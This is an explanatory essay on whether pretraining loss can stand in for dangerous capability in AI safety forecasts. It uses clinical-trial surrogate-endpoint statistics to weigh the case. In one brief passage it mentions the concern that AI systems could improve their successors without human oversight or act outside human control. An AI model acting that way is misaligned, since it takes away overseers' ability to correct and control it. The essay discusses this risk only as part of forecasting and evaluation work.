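# When pretraining loss can stand in for dangerous capability in safety forecasts

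## What is pretraining loss, and what is it asked to stand in for?

Pretraining loss measures how well a language model predicts text it was not trained on, with a lower loss meaning better prediction. For years AI developers have used it to compare training methods and plan large training runs. Some people who forecast the risks of AI now also use it as an early sign that a coming model will have abilities that could do severe harm, such as carrying out a skilled cyberattack or helping someone build a biological weapon. This second use needs much more justification, because predicting text and breaking into a computer are different skills, and a forecaster who infers one from the other has to show that they are correlated.

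### How developers compute the loss

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which often has 100,000 entries or more. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability.

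The score for this is the cross-entropy. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Do the same for each token in the text and average the results:

L = −(1/n) × the sum of ln p(token), where n is the number of tokens and p(token) is the probability the model gave each token, given the tokens before it.

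Suppose the model has read "I am afraid the train" and the text goes on "is running late", with each word a single token.

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| is | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| running | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| late | 0.8 | 0.223 |

The three logs add up to 2.749, and dividing by three gives a loss of 0.916. More than four fifths of the total comes from the one word that the model gave a low probability.

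This average is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is its exponential, here 2.5, which means the model did as well as if it had been choosing at each step among two and a half equally likely tokens. A log-perplexity of 0.91 converts to a perplexity of about 2.48, and 0.732 to about 2.08. Between the two, the typical (geometric mean) probability on the right token rises from about 40% to about 48%. These gains multiply across tokens, so the better model assigns a whole thousand-token passage roughly 10^77 times the probability that the worse one does.

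A model that predicts a text well can also be used to compress it, because an ideal code uses few bits for likely tokens and many for unlikely ones. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor on a very large body of data, and argues that most AI methods harness the intelligence that results. The intuition for treating loss as more than an engineering statistic is that following a proof or a program helps a model predict its next line.

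### Why the figure depends on the tokeniser and the text

Two developers can train equally good models and report different losses if their tokenisers differ. Suppose the tokeniser in the train example cuts "running" into "run" and "ning". If the model gives the whole phrase the same probability as before, the total loss is still 2.749, but it is now averaged over four tokens instead of three. The loss per token drops to 0.687 and the perplexity to 1.99, though the model predicts the text equally well. The lecture notes *Perplexity of a probability distribution* warn that changing the vocabulary size alone can reduce perplexity, and O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, makes this a main objection to using perplexity in regulation.

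OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports a concern that the company's published losses may not correct for the switch. A tokeniser with a bigger vocabulary tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict, so an uncorrected switch would make the later model look worse than it was.

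Bits per byte removes this distortion. It divides the total loss by the length of the raw text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters, instead of averaging over tokens, and it converts natural logs to base 2. The phrase "is running late" takes 16 bytes, counting the space before each word. Its total loss of 2.749 becomes 3.97 bits, or about 0.25 bits per byte, however the tokeniser splits the phrase. Anyone comparing models from different companies needs a correction like this. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), used a tokeniser-independent log-perplexity to compare 19 open-weight models (those whose parameters the public can download).

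Loss depends on the text used to measure it, whatever the units. Developers measure loss on a held-out set, which is text they have kept out of training. If some of it leaks into the training data, the model can partly recite it, and the loss falls without any gain in skill. Ivanov guarded against this by using only text more recent than the models' training data. The kind of text also matters. Source code is repetitive and has strict syntax, so it is usually easier to predict than prose. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), OpenAI's recent figures measure how well 13 models predict a fixed held-out set drawn from the company's own codebase.

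A held-out set is usually a mixture, too. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, objected that researchers commonly report one perplexity for text that contains many varieties of language, and built a benchmark that scores models on 546 domains separately. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) found that simple curves, shifted power laws, relate losses on different datasets, even when one model has trained only on code and another on none. Ivanov likewise found that losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix correlated strongly, though losses on single datasets correlated less well. So a broad trend in loss probably holds when the held-out text changes, though the absolute loss does not stay the same. This is less reassuring for a forecaster worried about one narrow field, such as virology, because the average loss over a broad mixture can fall while the loss on virology papers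 hardly changes.

### Two stages of training

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. If it is given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Post-training turns the base model into a product. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), lists what this stage teaches, including solving science problems, writing code and behaving as a helpful and honest assistant, and points out that pretraining loss does not depend on it.

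According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. The harness is the software that connects the model to tools and runs it through a task step by step. Developers measure loss after pretraining, but an attacker would use a system that also has post-training and a harness.

### From planned compute to loss

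A developer does not have to train a large model to get a fair idea of its loss. Loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow and as they train on more text, and researchers can fit that curve on small, cheap models and extend it. The most widely used version comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Even a skilled reader can't know, for example, which name a novelist will pick for a minor character. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, a and b from their smaller runs. The exponents a and b set how fast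 the second and third terms shrink as N and D grow.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose E is 0.6, the two penalties start at 0.2 each, and both exponents are 0.3. The loss is then 1.0. A tenfold increase in N and D halves both penalties, because 10^0.3 is about 2, and the loss falls to 0.8. Another tenfold increase lowers it to 0.7. The computation needed for training, called compute, grows roughly with N times D, so each tenfold increase in both multiplies compute by about a hundred, but the second lowers the loss by only half as much as the first.

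The constants depend on the training recipe, meaning the data, the architecture and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). Better recipes reach the same loss with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* adapts the same formula to separate the effect of scale from that of using parameters and data more efficiently. Forecasters can treat the recipe as fixed for one planned run, but to forecast the whole industry three years out, they have to guess at recipes that nobody has invented yet.

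### The capabilities that forecasters care about

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm, through misuse or because the model acts outside human control. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) lists the harms that concern regulators: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, and loss of control over AI systems. Skill at AI research should be included because a model that has it could bring about all the others sooner. Kaplan has expressed this kind of worry about AI systems improving their successors without human oversight.

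The term "dangerous capability" covers what a model can do, regardless of what it tends to do. A model that could write working malware counts as having the capability even if it refuses every request, because refusals can fail and people can steal models.

Evaluators test for such abilities in several ways. The easiest to run is a written exam with questions that only a specialist should be able to answer, for example on laboratory technique. In cybersecurity, evaluators can test more realistically by having the model break into a deliberately vulnerable machine on a sealed-off network and retrieve a hidden string of characters, which a program can check. Nobody can run the real test for biological weapons, so evaluators use harmless tasks that require similar skills, or compare how far novices get with and without the model's help.

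All of this is slow, and most of it has to wait for a finished model. Failure is also hard to interpret. A model may do badly because it lacks the skill, or because the evaluators gave it poor tools or too little time. In the second case, someone more patient may later get much better results from the same model.

Because single tests are narrow and go out of date, forecasters often turn to a capability index, one score fitted to a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The usual method comes from educational testing. It assumes that each model has an underlying ability C and each benchmark a difficulty d, and that the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

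expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − d)))

Here s sets how steep the curve is. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting all the models and benchmarks together puts them on one scale, even when two models were never tested on the same benchmark.

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 as released in March 2023 scores about 126, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, about 159. These scores are estimates. The 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130, which includes the score of GPT-4o, released a year later. Anthropic has an internal version, AECI, on which GPT-4o scores 127 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scores 142.5, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Both are within two points of Epoch AI's scores.

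The agreement is more reassuring about the arithmetic than about what the number means. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* likens the index to IQ. The modelling assumptions set the spacing of the scale, so a ten-point gain near the top may not be the same increase in ability as one near the bottom. The index also summarises general performance, so it contains information about skill in cyberattack or virology only to the extent that those skills rise with general performance.

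### The two-step forecast

To predict a model's capability, the forecaster first puts the size and data of the planned training run into the scaling law, which gives a predicted loss. A link function, a curve fitted to earlier models, then converts that loss into a predicted capability. This can be a benchmark score, a point on an index or, most ambitiously, the chance that the model passes a dangerous-capability test.

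Ivanov's work gives a concrete link function, a linear formula that estimates a model's ECI score from the base model's log-perplexity and the finished model's release date. Across the 19 models, it accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. That is a close fit, but the formula uses the date as well as the loss, so a forecaster who has only the loss has less information to predict from.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) observes that a long line of work supports the claim that loss scales predictably, while the literature on predicting specific capabilities is less conclusive. A developer can forecast its next model's loss to two decimal places and still be badly wrong about what that model can do.

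Forecasters still want the method to work, partly because loss is easy to measure. It takes one pass of the model over a text file, with no expert graders or sealed networks. Loss also changes smoothly. Every token adds a graded score, so slight progress is visible, whereas on a pass-or-fail hacking test, one model after another can score zero until, with little warning, one scores higher. Finally, developers can track loss during pretraining, months before they have a finished product to evaluate, and can use the scaling law to estimate it before training begins.

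Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between the leading models once those models score close to 100%, which has happened repeatedly. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, remarks that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss has a floor, the E of the scaling law, but models approach it gradually, and better predictors still get a lower loss as they near it.

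Compute is the obvious alternative to loss, but it doesn't reflect improvements in how models are trained. It is easier to count than almost anything else about a model, and Caputo argues that much of the lawmaking on advanced AI assumes that greater capability comes from scaling up pretraining. In a personal comment that Don't Worry About the Vase quotes, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, said that loss is a better guide than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration comes from getting more out of the same compute. Loss reflects those gains if they occur in pretraining.

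### Loss as a surrogate

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, which is called the true endpoint. For example, a trial of a new drug meant to prevent strokes may need thousands of patients and several years if it counts strokes, because most patients will not have one in any given year. High blood pressure is associated with strokes, and a drug can change blood pressure within weeks, so a trial that measures blood pressure instead can finish sooner with fewer patients.

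The saving comes with a risk, because the drug might lower blood pressure but also have another effect, on heart rhythm for instance, that causes more deaths than the lower blood pressure prevents. A well-established link between blood pressure and stroke in the population does not rule this out, because it is not evidence about the drug's other effects. Statisticians have worked out formal conditions under which a surrogate can replace the true endpoint.

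Pretraining loss corresponds to blood pressure in this example. The true endpoint is dangerous capability in the finished system, the models are the patients, and a treatment is any change a developer makes, such as more compute, cleaner data or a new kind of reinforcement learning. The change may affect capability by changing the loss or in some other way.

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures and proposed perplexity as a metric for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards, including common limits on development. Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Both accept that loss measures something real about a base model. The remaining dispute is over how much can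 be inferred from it about the system developers later build from that model, and whether that is enough to act on before anyone can test the system directly.

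## When can a surrogate replace the true endpoint within one trial?

Researchers have often called any convenient measurement a surrogate if it correlates well enough with the outcome they care about. Blood pressure and pretraining loss would both meet that standard. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a much stricter one, which most later work on surrogates either extends or disputes.

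His definition uses the null hypothesis, the assumption that a treatment makes no difference. A measurement is a surrogate if a test of the null hypothesis for that measurement is also a valid test of it for the true endpoint. Chance error aside, a treatment then changes the true endpoint if and only if it changes the surrogate.

The definition applies only to the treatments that a trial compares, so a claim that a surrogate is valid is incomplete unless it names them. Prentice thought blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not in a comparison of drugs that lower cholesterol, which can prevent heart attacks through a different mechanism.

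### The four criteria

Prentice derived conditions for checking the definition against data, and wrote them for event rates that change over time. *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases* (Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin, 1992) simplified them for yes-or-no outcomes. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) set them out as a list of four. Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true endpoint, and P(T | Z) is the probability of T among patients who received treatment Z.

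1. The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
2. The treatment affects the true endpoint: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
3. The surrogate is associated with the true endpoint: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
4. Given the surrogate, the true endpoint is independent of the treatment: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The fourth criterion matters most. For blood pressure, it means that once a doctor knows a patient's blood pressure, knowing which drug the patient took adds no information about the risk of a stroke.

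Suppose a trial assigns patients at random to a placebo, drug A or drug B, with 10,000 in each group. After six months, doctors record whether each patient's blood pressure is normal or high, and they count strokes over the next five years. These are invented results:

| Group | Blood pressure at six months | Patients | Strokes | Stroke rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Normal | 4,000 | 200 | 5% |
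| Placebo | High | 6,000 | 900 | 15% |
| Drug A | Normal | 8,000 | 400 | 5% |
| Drug A | High | 2,000 | 300 | 15% |
| Drug B | Normal | 8,000 | 560 | 7% |
| Drug B | High | 2,000 | 340 | 17% |

Overall, 11% of the placebo group have a stroke, compared with 7% on drug A and 9% on drug B. Both drugs lower blood pressure, both prevent strokes, and patients with normal blood pressure have fewer strokes, so the first three criteria hold for both. Drug A also meets the fourth, because patients with the same blood pressure have the same stroke rate whether they took the drug or the placebo. Drug B fails it, since at either level of blood pressure its patients have two more strokes per hundred than patients on the placebo, perhaps because the drug disturbs the heart's rhythm.

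A trial that stopped at six months would have rated the two drugs as equally good. To see why the fourth criterion rules out this mistake, write a group's overall risk as a weighted average over the levels of the surrogate:

P(T | Z) = the sum over s of P(T | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

If the criterion holds, the first factor is the same in every group, so a treatment can change the overall risk only by moving patients between levels of the surrogate. Researchers who know the placebo group's stroke rates can then predict a drug's stroke rate from blood pressure alone. For both drugs the prediction is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%, which is right for drug A and two percentage points too low for drug B.

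When a surrogate has more than two levels, a treatment can change it without changing the true endpoint. In an example constructed by Buyse and Molenberghs, the surrogate has three levels, at which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients have the event, regardless of treatment. In the control group, 10%, 60% and 30% of patients are at those levels, and in the treated group 30%, 20% and 50%. The treatment moves patients out of the middle level in both directions, and the effects cancel exactly, so 56% of each group have the event. Prentice excluded such cancellations by assumption. He expected the assumption to be harmless usually, but wanted researchers to justify it each time.

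The fourth criterion itself is harder for real surrogates to meet. Prentice discussed whether a diagnosis of "advanced" breast cancer could replace death from breast cancer in trials of screening. The criterion requires that screening make no difference to the death rate among women without that diagnosis, and also none among women with it. To meet the first requirement, the definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough to include nearly every dangerous tumour. To meet the second, it has to be narrow enough that finding the tumour early no longer helps. Broadening the definition therefore makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

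### Why no trial can prove the fourth criterion

The first three criteria each require a difference to exist, and a significance test in a large enough trial can give good evidence of one. The fourth requires that no difference remains. A significance test can't show this, because a trial that is too small can miss a real difference.

A bad surrogate passes more easily in a weaker trial. If the invented trial had only 100 patients per group, 40 patients on the placebo would have normal blood pressure, and two of them would have strokes. On drug B, 80 would have normal blood pressure, and five or six of them would have strokes. No test could reliably tell those rates apart, so drug B would pass.

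Freedman and colleagues recommended two tests. Researchers first test whether the treatment's effect differs between levels of the surrogate, since a harm at one level could offset a benefit at another. If the effect does not differ, they test whether any of it remains after adjusting for the surrogate, that is, among patients with the same surrogate value. A significant result on either test is strong evidence against the surrogate. If neither result is significant, researchers can conclude only that the data are "not inconsistent" with the criterion, which Freedman and colleagues called a rather weak form of validation.

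Buyse and Molenberghs encountered this problem in a trial of interferon in 190 people with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. The true endpoint was losing at least three lines on an eye chart after a year, and the candidate surrogate was losing at least two lines after six months. Interferon turned out to be harmful, multiplying the odds of the one-year loss by 1.93. Adjusting for the six-month result reduced that figure to 1.44, which was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.34). The surrogate formally passed, even though the remaining estimated effect, a 44% increase in the odds, was far from zero.

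### The proportion explained

Since researchers cannot show that the remaining effect is zero, Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for:

proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect / unadjusted effect)

If a treatment's effect is 0.50 before adjusting for the surrogate and 0.10 afterwards, the proportion explained is 1 − 0.10/0.50, or 80%. The proportion is 100% for a surrogate that meets the fourth criterion.

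Freedman and colleagues suggested that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the proportion of the treatment effect explained by the surrogate should be above some threshold such as 50% or 75%. According to *Using a Surrogate with Heterogeneous Utility to Test for a Treatment Effect* (2022), there is still no agreed threshold, though earlier work has tended to count 60% to 75% or more as large.

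Few trials can show that a surrogate clears any such threshold. Freedman and colleagues tried the method on a trial in which 3,806 men with high cholesterol took either cholestyramine, a drug that lowers it, or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. The drug's effect on heart disease was −0.26 on the log-odds scale, which is used for yes-or-no outcomes, and −0.13 after adjustment for cholesterol. The proportion explained was therefore 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 591%.

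The interval is so wide because the formula divides by the treatment's effect on the true endpoint, which the trial measured imprecisely. The estimate's standard error, the typical size of its chance error, was 0.12, so the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.50 to −0.02. Dividing by a number that might be close to zero can give almost any answer. Freedman and colleagues concluded that the unadjusted effect should be at least four times its standard error. They calculated that, even when a surrogate explains the whole effect, a trial with an effect of two standard errors has at most a 39% chance of showing that the surrogate explains more than half of it. With four standard errors that chance rises to 92%, but the chance of showing that the surrogate explains more than three quarters is only 25%.

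Buyse and Molenberghs got 45% for the eye trial, with an interval from −30% to 435%. With ten times as many patients and the same results, the interval would have been 22% to 75%. They also pointed out that researchers who have measured the effect on the true endpoint that precisely have much less need for a surrogate.

The proportion explained can fall below 0% or above 100% even without chance variation. In the invented trial, drug B lowers the overall stroke rate by two points, but among patients with the same blood pressure it raises the rate by two points. The proportion explained is therefore 1 − (2/−2), or 200%. Lower blood pressure should have prevented twice as many strokes as the drug actually did, so the result cannot be read as a proportion. The value is negative when the treatment looks more beneficial after adjustment for the surrogate than before, for example because it makes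 the surrogate worse but still helps patients.

Taylor, Wang and Thiébaut (2005), in *Counterfactual Links to the Proportion of Treatment Effect Explained by a Surrogate*, give conditions that keep a closely related version of the statistic between 0% and 100%. The treatment must not worsen the surrogate on average, a better surrogate value must not be associated with worse outcomes in either group, and the treatment must not do harm among patients with the same surrogate value. Drug B violates the last condition, and a safety check on a surrogate is meant to detect such unsuspected harm.

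The answer also depends on the scale. Freedman and colleagues gave an example in which the same data produce 50% on the log-odds scale and 73% on the excess-odds scale, and there is often no good reason to prefer one scale to the other.

### Adjusting for something the treatment has changed

A more basic objection would remain even if a trial had unlimited patients. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything settled before treatment. But by six months the drug has affected blood pressure, so patients in different groups with the same six-month reading may differ in other ways.

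For example, suppose that half the patients in each group of Drug B's trial have unrecorded artery disease. The disease makes blood pressure harder to lower, and it adds ten percentage points to the risk of stroke at any blood pressure. High blood pressure adds another five percentage points. The drug affects strokes only through blood pressure.

| Group | Blood pressure | Patients with healthy arteries, and their risk | Patients with diseased arteries, and their risk | Total strokes |
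|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Normal | 3,200 at 3% | 800 at 13% | 200 |
| Placebo | High | 1,800 at 8% | 4,200 at 18% | 900 |
| Drug B | Normal | 4,800 at 3% | 3,200 at 13% | 560 |
| Drug B | High | 200 at 8% | 1,800 at 18% | 340 |

The totals are the same as before, but now drug B has no side effect. It brings 4,000 people's blood pressure down to normal, which lowers each person's stroke risk by five percentage points and accounts for all 200 strokes it prevents. It appears harmful after adjustment only because it has moved many patients with diseased arteries into the normal category. They make up 40% of the patients with normal blood pressure in the drug group, compared with 20% in the placebo group.

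A trial can also make the opposite error and accept an unsound surrogate. If this drug also gave every patient an extra benefit of two points by some route unrelated to blood pressure, its counts would exactly match those of drug A, which met the fourth criterion perfectly. Enrolling more patients does not help a trial avoid either accepting an unsound surrogate or rejecting a sound one.

Arterial disease is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both the surrogate and the true endpoint. The surrogate is a collider, meaning that it has two causes, the treatment and the disease. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) explains that adjusting for a collider can create an association between the treatment and the outcome even when the treatment has no direct effect. Wolfson and Henn (2014) add in *Hard, harder, hardest* that scientists often understand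 a new biomarker too poorly to know which confounders to record.

### Mediation analysis

One reply is to face the confounding and try to separate the routes by which a treatment acts. Mediation analysis divides its total effect into an indirect effect, which goes through the surrogate, and a direct effect, which doesn't. Let S(1) be the blood pressure a patient would have on the drug, S(0) the blood pressure without it, and T(z, s) the outcome under treatment z if blood pressure were s. Averaged over patients:

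total effect = [T(1, S(1)) − T(1, S(0))] + [T(1, S(0)) − T(0, S(0))]

The first bracket is the indirect effect, where the patient takes the drug in both cases and only blood pressure changes. The second is the direct effect, where the patient starts taking the drug but blood pressure stays where it would have been without it. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives a proportion explained that has a causal meaning.

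No trial observes T(1, S(0)), the outcome for someone who takes the drug but keeps their untreated blood pressure. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* lists four assumptions needed to estimate it. There must be no unmeasured common cause of the treatment and the surrogate, of the treatment and the outcome, or of the surrogate and the outcome. The treatment also must not influence any common cause of the surrogate and the outcome, measured or not. Randomising the treatment satisfies the first two assumptions. It does not rule out common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, because patients' blood pressure was not assigned at random, and *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* warns that the assumption about these causes usually fails.

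If doctors in the invented trial had recorded arterial disease at the start, mediation analysis would give the right answer, because drug B makes no difference among patients who match on arterial disease and blood pressure. Without that record, researchers can still use a sensitivity analysis to estimate how much hidden confounding would overturn their result. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* did this for SARAH, a trial of hand exercises for people with rheumatoid arthritis. A moderate amount of confounding, 0.30 on the analysis's scale, was enough to reduce the estimated indirect effect to zero.

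Wolfson and Henn report that some statisticians reject the set-up because it involves hypothetically setting a biomarker to a chosen value, a manipulation that may not be plausible. For example, there is no way to hold a patient's blood pressure at its untreated level and change nothing else.

A good surrogate also need not be a mediator. It can capture a treatment's effect without being the route by which the treatment works, as *Doubly-robust evaluation of high-dimensional surrogate markers* (2020) points out. For instance, when an antibiotic clears an infection, the patient's temperature falls, and it may be a good guide to survival even if the fever never threatened the patient's life. Pretraining loss is more like the temperature, because it measures what a model has learned but does not itself give the model the abilities that come from that learning.

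### Principal surrogates

In 2002, Frangakis and Rubin proposed classifying patients by the pair of surrogate values each would have with and without the treatment, which avoids having to set the surrogate to any value. If the surrogate is blood pressure, and it can be either normal or high, there are four kinds of patient: those whose pressure would be normal either way, high either way, normal only with the drug, or normal only without it.

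These groups are called principal strata. The treatment can't move anyone between them, because a patient's pair of values is fixed before treatment starts, like age or sex. Comparing treated and untreated patients within a stratum is therefore fair, even if there are hidden confounders.

A surrogate is a principal surrogate if the treatment has no effect on the true endpoint among patients whose surrogate it would not change. Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, call this condition average causal necessity. They also require average causal sufficiency, which means that the treatment must affect the true endpoint among patients whose surrogate it changes by more than some amount. Without this second condition, a surrogate could qualify even if the treatment improved it without helping any patient.

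This definition distinguishes between the two explanations of drug B's results. If the drug has a harmful side effect, it causes strokes even among patients whose blood pressure it doesn't change, so blood pressure doesn't meet the definition. If the pattern comes from unrecorded arterial disease, the drug has no effect on strokes in those patients, so blood pressure meets it.

Unfortunately, no one can see which stratum a patient belongs to. A patient on drug B with normal blood pressure might have had normal blood pressure anyway, or might owe it to the drug. Wolfson and Henn describe three assumptions that reduce the problem:

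- Researchers can measure the surrogate in everyone, so no patient has the outcome before the measurement.
- All untreated patients have the same surrogate value.
- The treatment never moves the surrogate or the outcome in the wrong direction for any patient, which statisticians call monotonicity.

Vaccine trials fit the second assumption unusually well. In the HIV vaccine trials that Gilbert and Hudgens studied, people on the placebo have almost no immune response specific to HIV, so their untreated value is known. The only unknown is how strongly each of them would have responded to the vaccine. Gilbert and Hudgens predict this from a measurement taken before vaccination, using the vaccinated group to learn the relationship. Their method also assumes that the earlier measurement has no bearing on the risk of infection beyond what it implies about the immune response.

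Blood pressure varies a lot without treatment, so that method can't be used for it, and monotonicity is risky to assume. *The Promises of Multiple Experiments* (2025) evaluated a principal surrogate in four ways, with and without assuming monotonicity, partly because its data suggested that the treatment might lower the surrogate in some cases. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* makes the more general criticism that a principal stratum is an unknown, possibly very small subset of the population, and that estimating effects within it depends on assumptions no real experiment could disprove.

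Mediation and principal stratification can also disagree with each other and with the proportion explained. Taylor and colleagues compared the three percentages for a yes-or-no surrogate and outcome, and found that the proportion explained in general equals neither of the causal measures and can be far from both. They then ran simulations to see whether constraints from background knowledge would bring the three closer together. Constraints that researchers could check in trial data made very little difference, but unobservable ones sometimes improved the agreement.

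Causal methods of this kind have become common in vaccine research. Cancer researchers more often compare a treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the outcome, usually across many trials, according to *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022). That comparison would still be needed even if surrogates were perfectly validated within single trials. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, which covers experiments on products built with language models, Schultzberg (2026) proved that the fourth criterion can hold exactly in every experiment while the effects on the surrogate give no information about the effects on the outcome across experiments.

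## Does a surrogate that works within trials predict the effect of a new treatment?

Researchers validate a surrogate so they can predict a new treatment's effect on the true endpoint before anyone has measured it. A strong correlation between the surrogate and the endpoint across patients in past trials doesn't establish that such predictions will be accurate.

Some patients with breast cancer take drugs before surgery. If the tissue the surgeon removes contains no remaining invasive cancer, doctors call this a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses a meta-analysis, or joint analysis, of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had relapses and other serious events at 44% of the rate of the other patients. Yet a treatment's effect on the response rate barely predicted its effect on those events, accounting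 for 3% of the variation between trials (95% confidence interval 0% to 25%). *Standardizing pCR/MPR Assessment in NSCLC After Neoadjuvant Therapy* describes a similar mismatch in lung cancer.

Several things can cause this. A treatment may affect survival by a route that bypasses the surrogate, like the side effect of drug B in the invented stroke trial. Confounders, such as how aggressive a tumour is, can also make response correlate with survival even if the treatment's effects on them are unrelated.

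Another cause, arguably the most important according to Buyse and colleagues, is that doctors act on the surrogate. If a patient has no complete response, her doctor may prescribe more aggressive therapy after surgery. When that therapy works, a treatment that produced fewer complete responses can lead to the same survival as one that produced more. Similarly, a developer that gave extra post-training to models with a disappointing loss would weaken the link between loss and capability.

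### One pair of effects per trial

To predict the effect of a new treatment, researchers need to know how effects on the surrogate and the true endpoint have gone together in the past. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, therefore treated each trial as one data point. They first estimate two numbers for every trial: a, the treatment's effect on the surrogate, and b, its effect on the true endpoint. They then fit a line through the pairs. In the simplest version, the prediction for a new trial is:

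predicted b = mean of b + [cov(a, b) / var(a)] × (new a − mean of a)

Here var is the variance across trials, and cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two effects vary together. The quality of the prediction depends on the trial-level R²:

trial-level R² = cov(a, b)² / [var(a) × var(b)]

An R² of 1 means that all the trials lie exactly on the line. At 0.6, the line accounts for 60% of the variation in b, and the rest is scatter around the line.

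The individual-level R² is the squared correlation between patients' surrogate and true outcomes, after removing average differences between trials and between treatment groups. It helps a doctor judge how a particular patient will do, but someone deciding whether to approve a drug needs the trial-level R². For pretraining loss, individual-level surrogacy means that models with lower loss tend to be more capable, while trial-level surrogacy means that the effect of a training change on loss predicts its effect on capability. Agencies that assess whether health systems should pay for a treatment give trial-level evidence more weight than individual-level association or biological plausibility, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*.

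Buyse and colleagues tried their method on four ovarian cancer trials with 1,194 patients. The surrogate was the time until the disease got worse, and the true endpoint was survival. Four trials were too few to fit a line, so they divided the two larger trials by treatment centre, which gave 50 units. The trial-level R² was about 0.94 and the individual-level R² about 0.89, and they accepted the surrogate. For the same two larger trials, the proportion explained had been 134%, which is uninterpretable.

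They also re-examined the trial of interferon for macular degeneration, in which vision at six months had formally passed Prentice's fourth criterion as a surrogate for vision at one year. Across 36 centres, the trial-level R² was 0.69 and the individual-level R² was 0.48. They judged both too low for a reliable surrogate.

A single trial that isn't divided into smaller units provides only one pair of effects, one on the surrogate and one on the outcome. Researchers can draw a line from zero through that point, but without other points they can't estimate how far a new trial might fall from the line.

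A handful of trials is not much better. In *A unified framework for the evaluation of surrogate endpoints* (2010), Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues analysed five schizophrenia trials and warned that a regression on five points might give an overly optimistic R². When they instead grouped patients by the 176 investigators who treated them, R² was consistently lower, at roughly 0.5 to 0.68.

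One unusual trial can also make the relationship look much stronger. In ten trials of advanced colorectal cancer, Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (*Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, 2008) found a correlation of 0.99 between a treatment's effect on progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) and its effect on overall survival. Without one trial of 150 patients, the correlation was 0.74.

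### How large must the surrogate effect be?

R² has no natural cut-off above which it is good enough. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a more practical measure, the smallest treatment effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true endpoint.

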